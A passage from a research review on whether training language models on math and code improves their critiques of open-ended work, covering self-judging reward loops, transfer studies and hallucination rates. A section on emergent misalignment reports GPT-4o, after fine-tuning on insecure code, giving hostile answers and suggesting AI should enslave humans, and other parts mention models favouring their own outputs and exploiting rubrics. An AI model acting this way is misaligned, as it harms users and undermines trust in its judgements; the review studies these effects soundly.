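Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICL*, used GPT-4o-mini to label the types of error in small models' wrong answers and write critiques, rather than training a critic. They then put up to five of these critiques in a larger model's prompt before it attempted a new question. The version that did best overall used critiques of the errors that small models from the same family made most often.

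They also used critiques of science answers to help with mathematics, and critiques of mathematics answers to help with science. The science questions came from GPQA, a graduate-level test. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly. The two columns appear to come from different models, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Examples in the prompt | Mathematics | Science |
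|---|---|---|
| Five questions with correct answers | 56.3% | 68.6% |
| Critiques from the other subject | 58.4% | 72.6% |
| Critiques from the same subject | 59.7% | 74.4% |

Critiques from the other subject helped the model roughly two thirds as much as critiques from its own. Wu and colleagues' explanation is a sensible version of the shared-elements account. They suggest that some errors, such as skipping a step or ignoring a condition, occur in both subjects, while others, such as using the wrong formula, occur in only one.

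The evidence for transfer is suggestive at best. When Wu and colleagues scrambled the error labels, so that the critiques no longer matched the likely errors, the mathematics average was 57.3%. With science critiques and the right labels, it was only 1.1 points higher. Half of the mathematics average comes from a contest whose scores have a margin of error of almost five points either way, so the difference could easily be chance. The study measured how well the model solved problems with known answers, as *CRITIQUE-CODER* did, and the model read critiques but never had to write one.

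### A gain that a random reward matched

One recent study, *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026), does test judgement of other answers after training in mathematics. Gwak and Ritter trained a small model on 30 contest problems without an answer key. The model attempted each problem eight times and earned a reward for each answer that matched the majority. Some versions added a small bonus for attempts in which the model's uncertainty varied over the whole solution but changed smoothly from one part to the next.

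Gwak and Ritter then used 500 items from CriticBench, in which a model reads a question and a proposed answer, writes an analysis, and decides whether the answer is right. Half of the proposed answers were wrong. They scored only the verdicts, so a model could give a bad explanation and still get full credit.

The uncertainty bonus reportedly improved verdicts by 1.24 percentage points over training on majority agreement alone, which had made the model slightly worse. Compared with the original model, the version with the bonus improved by only 0.24 points, from 67.76% correct to 68.00%.

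As a control, Gwak and Ritter trained the model with a bonus given at random, and it also scored 68.00%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two runs is −1 to 1 percentage point. When they repeated the training with other problems, the random bonus did slightly better than the uncertainty bonus on a measure of how well the model identified wrong answers. The control therefore gives no reason to believe Gwak and Ritter's claim that gains in mathematics transferred to critique. However, the training was very short and used a small model, so the result doesn't rule out transfer from a longer programme.

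### Critics that train on open-ended work

Researchers can also train a critic directly on open-ended tasks. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, rewarded critiques that led to better revisions, using a judge model in place of an answer key. For each critique, another model wrote five revisions of the original answer, and the judge compared each of them with the original. The critique's reward was:

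critique utility = (revisions preferred to the original + half the ties) / number of revisions

If the judge prefers the revision in three of the five comparisons, prefers the original in one and calls one a tie, the utility is 3.5 / 5, or 70%. In practice, the judge made each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because the order can affect its choice.

The table shows the results for one small model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, before and after training as a critic. A different judge, GPT-4, scored the test.

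| Task | Utility before training | Utility after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 83.5% | 90.4% | 6.9 |
| Summaries | 63.4% | 77.4% | 14.0 |
| Answering questions | 87.1% | 94.3% | 7.2 |
| Mathematics | 60.1% | 70.7% | 10.6 |
| Code | 59.7% | 72.5% | 12.8 |

The critic improved on all five tasks, and the summaries improved as much as the code. This is good evidence that a critic can learn from open-ended work, but not that its skill transfers, because the training included all five tasks.

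The utility scores also make the critiques look more useful than they were. When models revised their own answers without a separate critic, the judge preferred the revisions 72.6% of the time on average. That rate was 70.8% with critiques from the untrained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and 81.1% with critiques from the trained version. Most of the preference for revised answers therefore comes from having a second draft. A critique could describe a nonexistent fault and still earn a high score because the new draft happened to be better.

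Xi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on summaries of news articles, which a reward model scored. Revision with an untrained critic raised the average score from 19.69 to 19.94, and a trained critic raised it to 20.81. But the critic had trained on other news summaries, and the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so the critic may have learned what that model scores highly rather than what makes a good summary. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) likewise trains critics directly on creative writing and research reports, with 6,000 training requests for each.

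### The missing comparison

None of these studies included the obvious experiment, which is to train a critic only on mathematics or code and then compare its critiques of essays, legal documents or medical advice with those the same model wrote before training. A brief search for such an experiment from 2026 also found none, though one may exist.

Yu and colleagues could have trained a critic on mathematics and code alone and tested it on dialogue and summaries. This would not have been especially difficult, because they already had suitable tasks and an untrained critic for comparison. The closest existing result is probably from Zheng and colleagues' medical step checker, but that transfer was from medicine to mathematics and involved no written critiques.

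An untrained critic can also do badly for reasons that have little to do with finding errors. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, only 43.4% of the untrained critic's responses followed the required format. In 330 of the 354 cases where it reported an error, it gave the same criticism, that the other model had not verified its work, along with an instruction to run the test script. Training on code could correct both habits and so greatly improve the critic's performance on legal memos as well, even if it became no better at detecting conclusions that don't follow from the evidence.

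## Models trained on checkable answers that judge their own open-ended ones

CriticGPT and most of the other trained critics reviewed work by a different model. A model can also judge its own answers, and developers can use its judgements as rewards when they train it on tasks that no program can check. A fault in its judgement then affects how it learns to write, as well as the critiques it gives users. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, released in 2025, this way and expected practice on checkable tasks to improve the model's judgement of everything else.

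### How Kimi K2 judges its own answers

The method relies on rubrics, written standards for judging an answer. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a loop that works roughly as follows.

1. Before reinforcement learning starts, K2 learns to judge from public and in-house collections of preferences between answers.
2. K2 writes several answers to an open-ended request.
3. K2 then acts as the critic. It compares the answers in pairs, using the rubrics, and ranks them.
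4. Reinforcement learning makes the kinds of answer that earned an above-average reward more likely.
5. K2 also attempts tasks with a verifier, such as mathematics and code. The developers use these attempts to keep updating the critic.
6. The updated critic ranks the next batch of open-ended answers.

Suppose K2 writes four answers to the question of whether the supplier knew about the March deadline. The developers don't say how they turn a ranking into a reward, but a simple rule could reward each answer with the share of comparisons it wins. The rewards would then be 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Training subtracts the average, 0.5, so the top two answers become more likely and the bottom two less likely. This happens even if all four answers wrongly infer that the sales manager heard about the deadline at the meeting. K2 can learn to avoid a fault from a ranking only if some of the ranked answers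 don't have it.

The five published rubrics are mostly about manner, and none covers whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. The three core rubrics cover whether an answer is clear and relevant, keeps a conversation flowing, and sticks to the substance without flattery. The other two forbid K2 from praising the user's question at the start and from explaining why its own answer is good. Staff also write rubrics for particular kinds of request, and those may be more demanding.

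The developers acknowledge that their rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, because they discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear answer. An answer that says the supplier knew could therefore rank above one that says the minutes don't settle whether it did. K2's critic only has to rank answers, so the loop gives it little practice in locating or explaining faults.

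### What the Kimi reports show

The critic's skill has to transfer in the fifth step. Training with a verifier can teach the critic to prefer a solution of x² = 5x that finds both roots over one that finds only 5. The developers expect this training to also make the critic better at choosing between two essays or two pieces of advice.

The evidence offered is that K2 writes good open-ended answers. On a creative-writing test with a language model as the judge, K2 won 85.0% of comparisons, while Claude Opus 4 won 68.5% and DeepSeek-V3 59.3%. In July 2025, K2 also ranked fifth overall on a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind votes by users. The votes are particularly useful evidence because they didn't come from K2 or any other model.

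These results don't show that training on mathematics improved K2's judgement. K2 had also learned from preference data, rubrics written by people, and a huge amount of text, any of which could explain its success. The fairest test would be to train a second copy of K2 in the same way but without the updates from checkable tasks. If the original judged open-ended answers better than the second copy, those updates would explain the difference. *Kimi K2* doesn't report this comparison, or how often the critic agreed with people about open-ended answers.

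Moonshot kept part of the design. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) presents its method as an extension of K2's self-critique, using generative reward models, which are language models that evaluate answers. These now judge coding, web searches and documents as well as conversation, and the developers use several alternative rubrics to make it harder for the model to exploit any one of them. The paper describes the reward models as working on top of verified rewards but doesn't mention updating them with results from checkable tasks, so it is unclear whether Moonshot kept the fifth step. Kimi announced its K3 model in July 2026 but left the details of training to a later technical report.

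*Kimi K2.5* reports one encouraging sign of transfer, a rise of 1.7 to 2.2 percentage points on three text-only tests after reinforcement learning on visual tasks with checkable answers. The transfer is in answering questions rather than judging answers, and the comparison has no control model given the same amount of other training.

### Training in mathematics and scores elsewhere

Controlled studies of how models answer questions are still relevant, because K2 uses the same model to answer and to judge. If training in mathematics changes how a model handles other subjects in general, its answers in those subjects should change too.

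Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. A base model has learned to continue text but has had little or no training in answering requests. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The other two learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating worked solutions from a larger model. One imitated solutions with long reasoning, and the other imitated solutions without it.

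Huan and colleagues tested the models on four mathematics tests, four tests of other reasoning (science, code, planning and health) and four tests that they call non-reasoning (such as following instructions). They then calculated a Transferability Index for each of the last two groups:

relative gain on a test = (score after training − score before) / score before

Transferability Index = 100 × average relative gain in the group / average relative gain in mathematics

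An index of 50 means the average relative gain was half as large as in mathematics, and a negative index means performance got worse. The table gives the average scores, recalculated from the individual tests.

| Tests | Base model | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, no long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
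| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

The published average for reinforcement learning on other reasoning tests is 60.0, but the four scores behind it (57.7, 40.6, 65.4 and 40.2) average 51.0. The published 45.2 for imitation without long reasoning is also wrong and should be 44.1. Reinforcement learning still does best in every row after these corrections. Imitating mathematical solutions badly damaged performance on the non-reasoning tests, while reinforcement learning on the same problems did not.

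A survey of existing models gave similar results. In its main comparison, all nine models trained by imitation had a negative index for non-reasoning tests, while four of the five trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment because the models also differed in their starting points and training data.

A high index can be mistaken for strong transfer when it comes from a small gain in mathematics, because the index divides by that gain. The copy that imitated solutions without long reasoning, for example, has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning because it gained little in mathematics.

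A low starting score causes a similar problem. On ACPBench, a multiple-choice test of planning, the base model scored 10.7, probably less than it would have got by guessing. Reinforcement learning raised this to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%, compared with 35% on the science test. The recalculated index for other reasoning is about 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for imitation with long reasoning, so by this measure imitation transferred slightly better. Without ACPBench, the index is 15 for reinforcement learning and roughly zero for imitation, so reinforcement learning did transfer better to the other three tests, but it transferred much less than the published index of 79.6 suggests.

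### A hallucination test with scores below chance

HaluEval is the closest of the twelve tests to critique. The model being tested has to judge whether a text contains a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement made up by a model. The base model scored 35.7, the copy with reinforcement learning scored 40.7, and the two imitation copies scored 2.3 and 3.3.

Huan and colleagues scored HaluEval by accuracy, averaged over three tasks, and gave the models no examples of how to answer. Each answer is either yes or no, so random guessing should score about 50%. It is much more likely that the imitation copies rarely gave a plain yes or no that the scoring program could recognise than that they judged the texts and were right only 2.3% of the time. A model that did that would have to distinguish hallucinations very well, since reversing its answers would make nearly all of them correct.

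The gain from reinforcement learning is hard to interpret for the same reason. The rise from 35.7 to 40.7 could mean that the model recognised more hallucinations, or just that it gave a usable answer more often. Accuracy alone cannot show that training in mathematics made the model a better judge. Separate figures for usable answers, hits and false alarms would help. A similar doubt applies to CoQA, a test of conversational questions, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. That rise accounts for almost nine tenths of the total relative gain on the four non-reasoning tests.

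Huan and colleagues asked the models to write a resignation email and looked for words that the base model would have ranked differently. They found 14 such words (or parts of words) in the answer from the copy trained with reinforcement learning and 158 in the answer from the copy trained by imitation. Many of the 158 were expressions such as "Wait", "Hmm", "Alternatively" and "check". The imitation-trained copy had learned to sound as if it was checking its work, even in an email, while its score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3. Words like these in a model's self-critique are therefore poor evidence that it has found a problem.

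### Mathematics with a verifier, chat with a reward model

Comparisons between mathematical and conversational training usually change both the questions and the source of the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated these two factors. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm and 5,000 questions each, but varied whether the questions came from competition mathematics, a mixture of academic subjects, or ordinary chat, and whether a verifier or a reward model scored the answers. The reward model was not given the correct answers.

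The table shows results on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on two tests of open-ended answers, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for answer length. Arena-Hard works similarly but uses harder requests.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
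| None (base model) | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Mixed subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mixed subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

All five trained models have similar MATH500 scores, but their AlpacaEval scores range from 29.9 to 61.2. A developer who looked only at MATH500 could not tell which model writes the best open-ended answers. Changing the reward made little difference on mathematics questions, probably because two correct solutions to a competition problem don't differ much in other ways. On mixed subjects, it added 12.7 points to the AlpacaEval score.

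Training on chat transferred surprisingly well to mathematics. It raised the MATH500 score by 7.6 points, nearly as much as training on mathematics did, although only 4.4% of the chat questions were about mathematics or statistics. As with Zheng and colleagues' medical step checker, the gain probably came from mathematics the base model had already learned.

Much of the jump from 4.3 to 29.9 after training in mathematics probably comes from learning what an answer should look like, which makes it weaker evidence of transfer in the other direction than it looks. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's responses reached the length limit without finishing, compared with 3.2% after training in mathematics. A judge is likely to mark down an unfinished response, even if it starts sensibly.

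The timing supports this explanation. After one pass through the mathematics questions, the model's MATH500 score had already risen from 71.6 to 75.6, but its AlpacaEval score was only 3.0. By the fifth pass, the AlpacaEval score had reached 27.2, and ten more passes added less than three points. Its programming score rose from 7.3 to 81.1 between the first and fifth passes, although the training contained almost no programming. That rise was too fast for the model to have learned to program from mathematics, and Yin and colleagues think the early scores mostly reflect how soon each model learned the format of a response.

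They also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already answer requests. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while training on chat with a reward model raised it to 35.1. The 2.5-point gain is the best available estimate of how much mathematics training improves chat when a model already produces the expected form of answer. It may be too low for other models, because Llama also improved less in mathematics, by 3.2 points on MATH500 compared with 8.2 for Qwen, and so had less improvement to transfer.

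The advantage of chat training also comes partly from the close match between training and test, not only from better writing. The reward model used in chat training predicts which answers people will like, and AlpacaEval's judge does much the same. The judge and the trained model also both came from the Qwen family. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead, the scores fell to 8.9 after mathematics training and 21.9 after chat training. The order stayed the same, so bias towards a related model is unlikely to explain the difference.

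These results support the K2 developers' decision to use something other than a verifier to reward open-ended answers. Yin and colleagues didn't test whether a verifier can improve the judge, because they used a separate reward model and never updated it.

### Sharing the writer's blind spots

A model that judges its own work may miss faults that an outside critic would find, because it can repeat the reasoning that caused them. Suppose a model writes 100 memos, 20 of which contain an unsupported inference. In 12 of them, the model infers that someone who attended a meeting knew everything on the agenda. The other eight contain slips that it would recognise on a second reading. If the model still accepts the inference about meetings when it reviews the memos, it can find at most eight of the 20 faults, however carefully it reads. A critic that rejects that inference could find all 20.

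Models also tend to prefer their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models scored their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Training a model to recognise its own text strengthened the preference.

K2's loop compares K2's answers only with each other, so a bias toward its own work cannot favour one answer merely because K2 wrote it. But K2 may still pick the answers that sound most like its usual writing. Training then makes such answers more common, so a small bias could grow over many rounds. A bias toward its own work would matter directly if a user asked K2 to choose between its own draft and a lawyer's.

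### Correcting an answer without outside help

The classic evidence on self-correction is negative. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their answers without telling them whether the answers were right. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies had reported improvements, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This gave the model outside feedback and kept it from changing right answers.

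That finding is now mainly of historical interest for mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo et al., 2025) showed that a model can learn to re-examine its own steps when training rewards it for correct final answers. Many current models now do this routinely. But that training used tasks with checkable answers, so it is weaker evidence about whether a model can correct a policy paper by itself.

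*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether 14 models would correct the same errors in a user's message and in an answer that the model appeared to have started itself. The models often corrected the user's error but continued from their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference, which suggests that the models, like Gick and Holyoak's students, often had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it until prompted. Tsui planted the errors, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors that a model makes because it has learned something false.

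More checking is also not always better. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training an earlier model, K2 Thinking, to use fewer words when it reasoned. The model's output shrank by 25% to 30% and it repeated its checks much less often, with almost no loss of accuracy, so many of those checks had evidently achieved little. When the training covered only mathematics and programming, the model also became briefer on other subjects. So a habit of checking, or of not checking, can transfer to a new domain whether or not it is useful there.

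### A verifier that helped on one task and not on another

K2's loop trains the model on judgements, so the judge's mistakes can accumulate in the model. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, studied this risk with models that answer questions about images. The judge was a separate model, Gemini-3.1-Pro or Gemini-2.5-Pro, so the experiments don't cover the blind spots that come from a model judging its own answers.

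For each question, the learner wrote four answers and the judge scored them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring answer less likely. Lin tested each learner on the training questions and on questions held out from training.

With Gemini-3.1-Pro as the judge, a small learner improved from 65.0% to 73.0% on held-out questions from MathVista, a test of mathematics with images. With the same judge, the learner's accuracy on MMMU, which covers many college subjects, rose by 3.8 percentage points on the training questions but fell by 0.8 points on the held-out ones. Across six combinations of learner and judge, MMMU accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points on the training questions and fell by an average of 1.4 points on the held-out ones.

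The loss is small, and the held-out test had only 200 questions. All six combinations used the same questions, so their results are not independent. The evidence for a lack of improvement is stronger than the evidence for harm. The lack of improvement is enough to show that a developer cannot rely on rising scores during training or on a judge's success with a different task.

The judge was only part of the problem, since even perfect judgement would have produced little transfer with this method. When Lin used the correct answers instead of the judge to choose between responses, the average gain on MMMU was 6.7 points on the training questions but only 0.8 points on the held-out ones.

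Lin separates the two causes geometrically. Training changes a model's parameters in some direction. Let V be the direction that comes from the judge's choices, P the direction that correct choices on the training questions would give, and Q the direction that correct choices on the held-out questions would give. A small enough step in direction V is certain to improve the training objective on the held-out questions if

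angle between V and P + angle between P and Q < 90°

The first angle measures how far the judge's mistakes change the direction of training. The second measures how much the changes needed for the two sets of questions differ. On MathVista the angles were about 41° and 39°, so the condition held. For a larger learner with the other judge on MMMU, they were about 68° and 72°. The condition guarantees nothing in that case, but Lin measured the angle between V and Q directly, and it was slightly more than 90°. That learner's held-out accuracy fell from 53.3% to 48.4%. Correct choices also lowered it, to 51.3%, even though P and Q were less than 90° apart. The angles describe only the first small step of training, so they cannot fully predict the result of a whole run.

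One remedy was to keep only pairs where the judge was highly confident that the chosen answer was right. For the small learner with Gemini-3.1-Pro, this raised the share of chosen answers that were correct from 41% to 64% and cut the share of pairs in which the judge preferred a wrong answer to a right one from 12.0% to 4.6%. Across the six combinations, the average held-out result changed from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.0. Choosing pairs by the gap between the two scores didn't work, because an answer can score far above a bad one and still be wrong. K2's pairwise rankings have the same weakness unless the critic also judges whether the winner is good enough.

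### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A model that judges its own answers well should often be able to tell when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on which a model may decline to answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model that is very strong in mathematics, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm calls this figure the hallucination rate:

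hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

The obvious explanation is that Astra can't detect which of its answers are doubtful, but a model could also detect that an answer is doubtful and give it anyway. In the terms used for critics, the first problem is low sensitivity to its own errors, and the second is a response criterion that lets too many of them through.

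We cannot tell these possibilities apart using the rate. For example, two models might each get 500 of 1,000 questions right if they had to answer all of them.

| | Model that recognises its doubtful answers | Model that declines at random |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 500 | 371 |
| Wrong answers | 295 | 371 |
| Declined, would have been wrong | 205 | 129 |
| Declined, would have been right | 0 | 129 |
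| Hallucination rate | 59% | 59% |

The first model declines only questions it would have got wrong, so it must have some way of identifying them. The second has no way of identifying the questions it would get wrong. Both have the same rate as Astra.

Training rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while declining is worth nothing. The incentive was stronger in Yin and colleagues' experiments on mixed subjects, where a wrong answer carried no penalty but a response with no recognisable final answer lost half a point. A model trained this way should learn to answer however unsure it is, and K2's preference for confident answers also encourages this.

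Other leading models guess much less. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. This wide range among strong models suggests that training strongly influences how readily a model guesses. Argon's low rate doesn't show that it judges its own knowledge more accurately than Astra does, because a model can also achieve a low rate by declining many questions it would have answered correctly.

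Researchers could test whether Astra knows which of its answers are doubtful by asking it how likely each one is to be correct, or by telling it that wrong answers will lose points. If it knows, it should respond to the penalty by withholding mostly the doubtful answers. If it doesn't, it will withhold right answers about as readily as wrong ones. Based on the published rate alone, a readiness to guess is at least as plausible an explanation as a lack of self-knowledge. The difference matters to someone who relies on Astra to review its own legal memo, because a clear instruction to flag doubtful claims could largely correct a readiness to guess but not a lack of self-knowledge.

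## Do findings about people apply to language models?

There is no direct test of whether training on mathematics or code improves a model's critiques of open-ended work. One could instead rely on the much larger body of research on people, for the following reasons.

1. People who practise in one field usually improve little in distant fields.
2. This happens because they know too little about the new field, don't notice that what they learned applies there, or have learned something that works only on the practised task.
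3. The same obstacles limit language models.
4. Therefore, a model that learns to find errors in mathematics will improve little at finding errors in law or policy.

There is strong evidence that practice on tasks such as chess and n-back does little to improve other skills. The evidence against transfer is weaker for explicit teaching, since 25 minutes of instruction on sampling made people better at judging everyday arguments. The three explanations for poor transfer are reasonable, but only one has had a clean test. Gick and Holyoak's experiments with hints tested whether people fail to notice that something they have learned applies to a new problem. The comparison between people and models is the weakest part of the argument, because models know far more than students but also face obstacles that students don't.

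### Bringing out an ability or teaching one

Studying algebra cannot teach contract law to a student who doesn't know it, but a language model has usually processed a great deal of contract law before fine-tuning. Training the model in mathematics therefore doesn't have to teach it law. It may only need to bring out an ability the model already has, for instance by making it check each step before it answers. This is probably how training on medicine made Zheng and colleagues' model better at checking mathematics.

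Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches a model new skills and how much it brings out skills the model already has. Some point out that a model earns a reward only for a correct solution, so it learns nothing from problems it never solves. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes this view but supports the opposing one, that a model can get better at simple steps and then combine them into solutions it could not produce before.

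A common way to test this is to give the model several attempts at each problem. If it has a chance p of solving a problem on any one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance on one attempt, before and after training | Chance of a success in 32 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|
| 10% → 60% | 97% → almost 100% |
| 1% → 10% | 28% → 97% |
| 0% → 10% | 0% → 97% |

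In the top row, training greatly improves results on a single attempt but barely changes them over 32 attempts, which suggests that it mostly brought out an existing ability. But the middle row shows a large gain over 32 attempts on a problem the model could already solve occasionally. Yin and colleagues found that training on either mathematics or chat improved results on 90 contest problems at every number of attempts up to 32, which fits both accounts. They also found that 1,000 training questions produced most of the gains in mathematics and code, which is easier to explain if the model already had much of the ability.

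If training mainly brings out ability a model already has, a short course in mathematics could greatly improve the model's legal critiques. The improvement would depend on how much legal ability the model had but wasn't using, so a model that already reviews legal memos as well as its knowledge allows would gain nothing. A clear instruction to check each inference might work as well as the course.

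### Shared weights and varied training

A model uses one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for every subject, so a change made for one can affect all the others. *InstructReplay* (2026) found that training on short factual answers harmed performance on unrelated tasks, largely by making models answer briefly. Three chat models were trained on sets of 9,600 factual questions with answers averaging about 30 tokens (words or parts of words), while the original models' answers to general requests averaged about 340. After the training, the share of responses to difficult reasoning problems in which a program could find no answer rose from 6% to 45%. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose responses shrank most tended to lose the most accuracy in following instructions.

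Models also have much longer and more varied training than any school course. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) argues that varied, realistic experience can produce transfer that does not appear in simple laboratory tasks. In one experiment it describes, Hill and colleagues (2020) trained two models on the same instructions and tested them on the same new combinations of words. One model carried out the instructions in a simulated world, and the other only classified screenshots from it. The first handled the new combinations perfectly, while the second did substantially worse.

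Carvalho and Lampinen describe a similar contrast in mice. On a standard two-choice task, mice typically need 10,000 trials to reach about 67% accuracy. When mice could explore a maze with 63 junctions, they learned an efficient route to a reward after finding the reward about ten times. Carvalho and Lampinen caution against comparing the two rates of learning directly, and the tasks differ in many ways. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to treat n-back results as a general law of learning.

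The argument gives less support to training a critic only on mathematics, because that training is narrow. It fits better with Zeng and colleagues' finding that a checker learned more from a mixture of subjects. A model's varied early training may still give it general abilities that later mathematics training can draw on, but this needs to be shown for critique.

### Emergent misalignment

Research on harmful behaviour provides evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread to unrelated tasks. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, the model then wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes suggested that AI should enslave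 humans. The original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

The 20% figure comes from eight selected questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was only 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The effect also largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the insecure code as material for a security course, which suggests that the model had learned something about the writer's intentions as well as code. But Nadaf did not find that drop in a smaller model, which gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

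The training seems to have spread a disposition rather than a skill. GPT-4o could already describe how to harm people, and the training made it more willing to do so. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They trained two models on advice written in an evil character, and separate copies on advice that was merely wrong. The models trained on the evil character also showed it in answers on other subjects, while their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. Training on wrong advice lowered MMLU scores and produced almost no misalignment, strictly defined as clear malice or support for illegal or unethical acts.

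Several researchers explain the spread by saying that fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model learned earlier. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern pushed the model towards misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) strengthened such patterns in four other models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Nadaf blocked a related set of patterns during training, and the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, so this result does not show that blocking the patterns stops only the spread.

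Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning each model, they measured how closely its internal activity on each test question resembled its activity on the training examples. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training examples by this measure. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Changing the format of the training examples but not their content, for instance from advice to code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

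This looks more like Thorndike's shared elements than a complete change of character. The distance measure also improves on Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, because a computer calculates it before anyone sees the results. However, Li and colleagues reported the result from the part of the model that gave the best correlation, although many other parts gave similar ones. They also seem to have calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which would make distance look like a better guide to any single question than it is.

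Training a critic on mathematics could also spread a disposition to other domains, such as a greater readiness to object. Emergent misalignment makes this quite plausible, but it is little evidence about whether the model would get better at telling bad inferences from good ones.

### Different standards and incomplete rewards

Extra knowledge would not remove every obstacle to transfer, because McPeck's point that fields have their own standards also applies to models. A mathematical proof must exclude every exception, but a civil claim usually only has to be more likely true than not. A critic that applies the standard for proofs to a legal case will reject circumstantial evidence that a judge would accept, however much law it has learned.

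Training also improves what the reward measures, which may not be what a user needs. Yin and colleagues compared their models with General-Reasoner-4B, which was trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions from a wider range of subjects. It scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, practically the same as the 29.9 for their model trained on 5,000 mathematics questions. The verifier checked only final answers, and many more such checks did not teach the other qualities people want in an open-ended answer. People have this problem too when they study for a test, but a student can also learn from a teacher's puzzled look at an explanation, while a model trained only on verdicts gets no such feedback.

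### Error signals inside the model

If a model represents errors much the same way in every field, training it to act on that representation in mathematics might help in other fields too. Researchers look for such representations with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. They often score a probe by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong item a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

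Early results suggested that these signals were specific to a task. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained probes on four models' answers to ten sets of questions. For one model, the probes had AUCs of 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on both mathematics and a test of what pronouns refer to. On a different task from the one it was trained on, a probe rarely did better than a simple measure of the model's confidence in its own words. The main exceptions were pairs of tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts.

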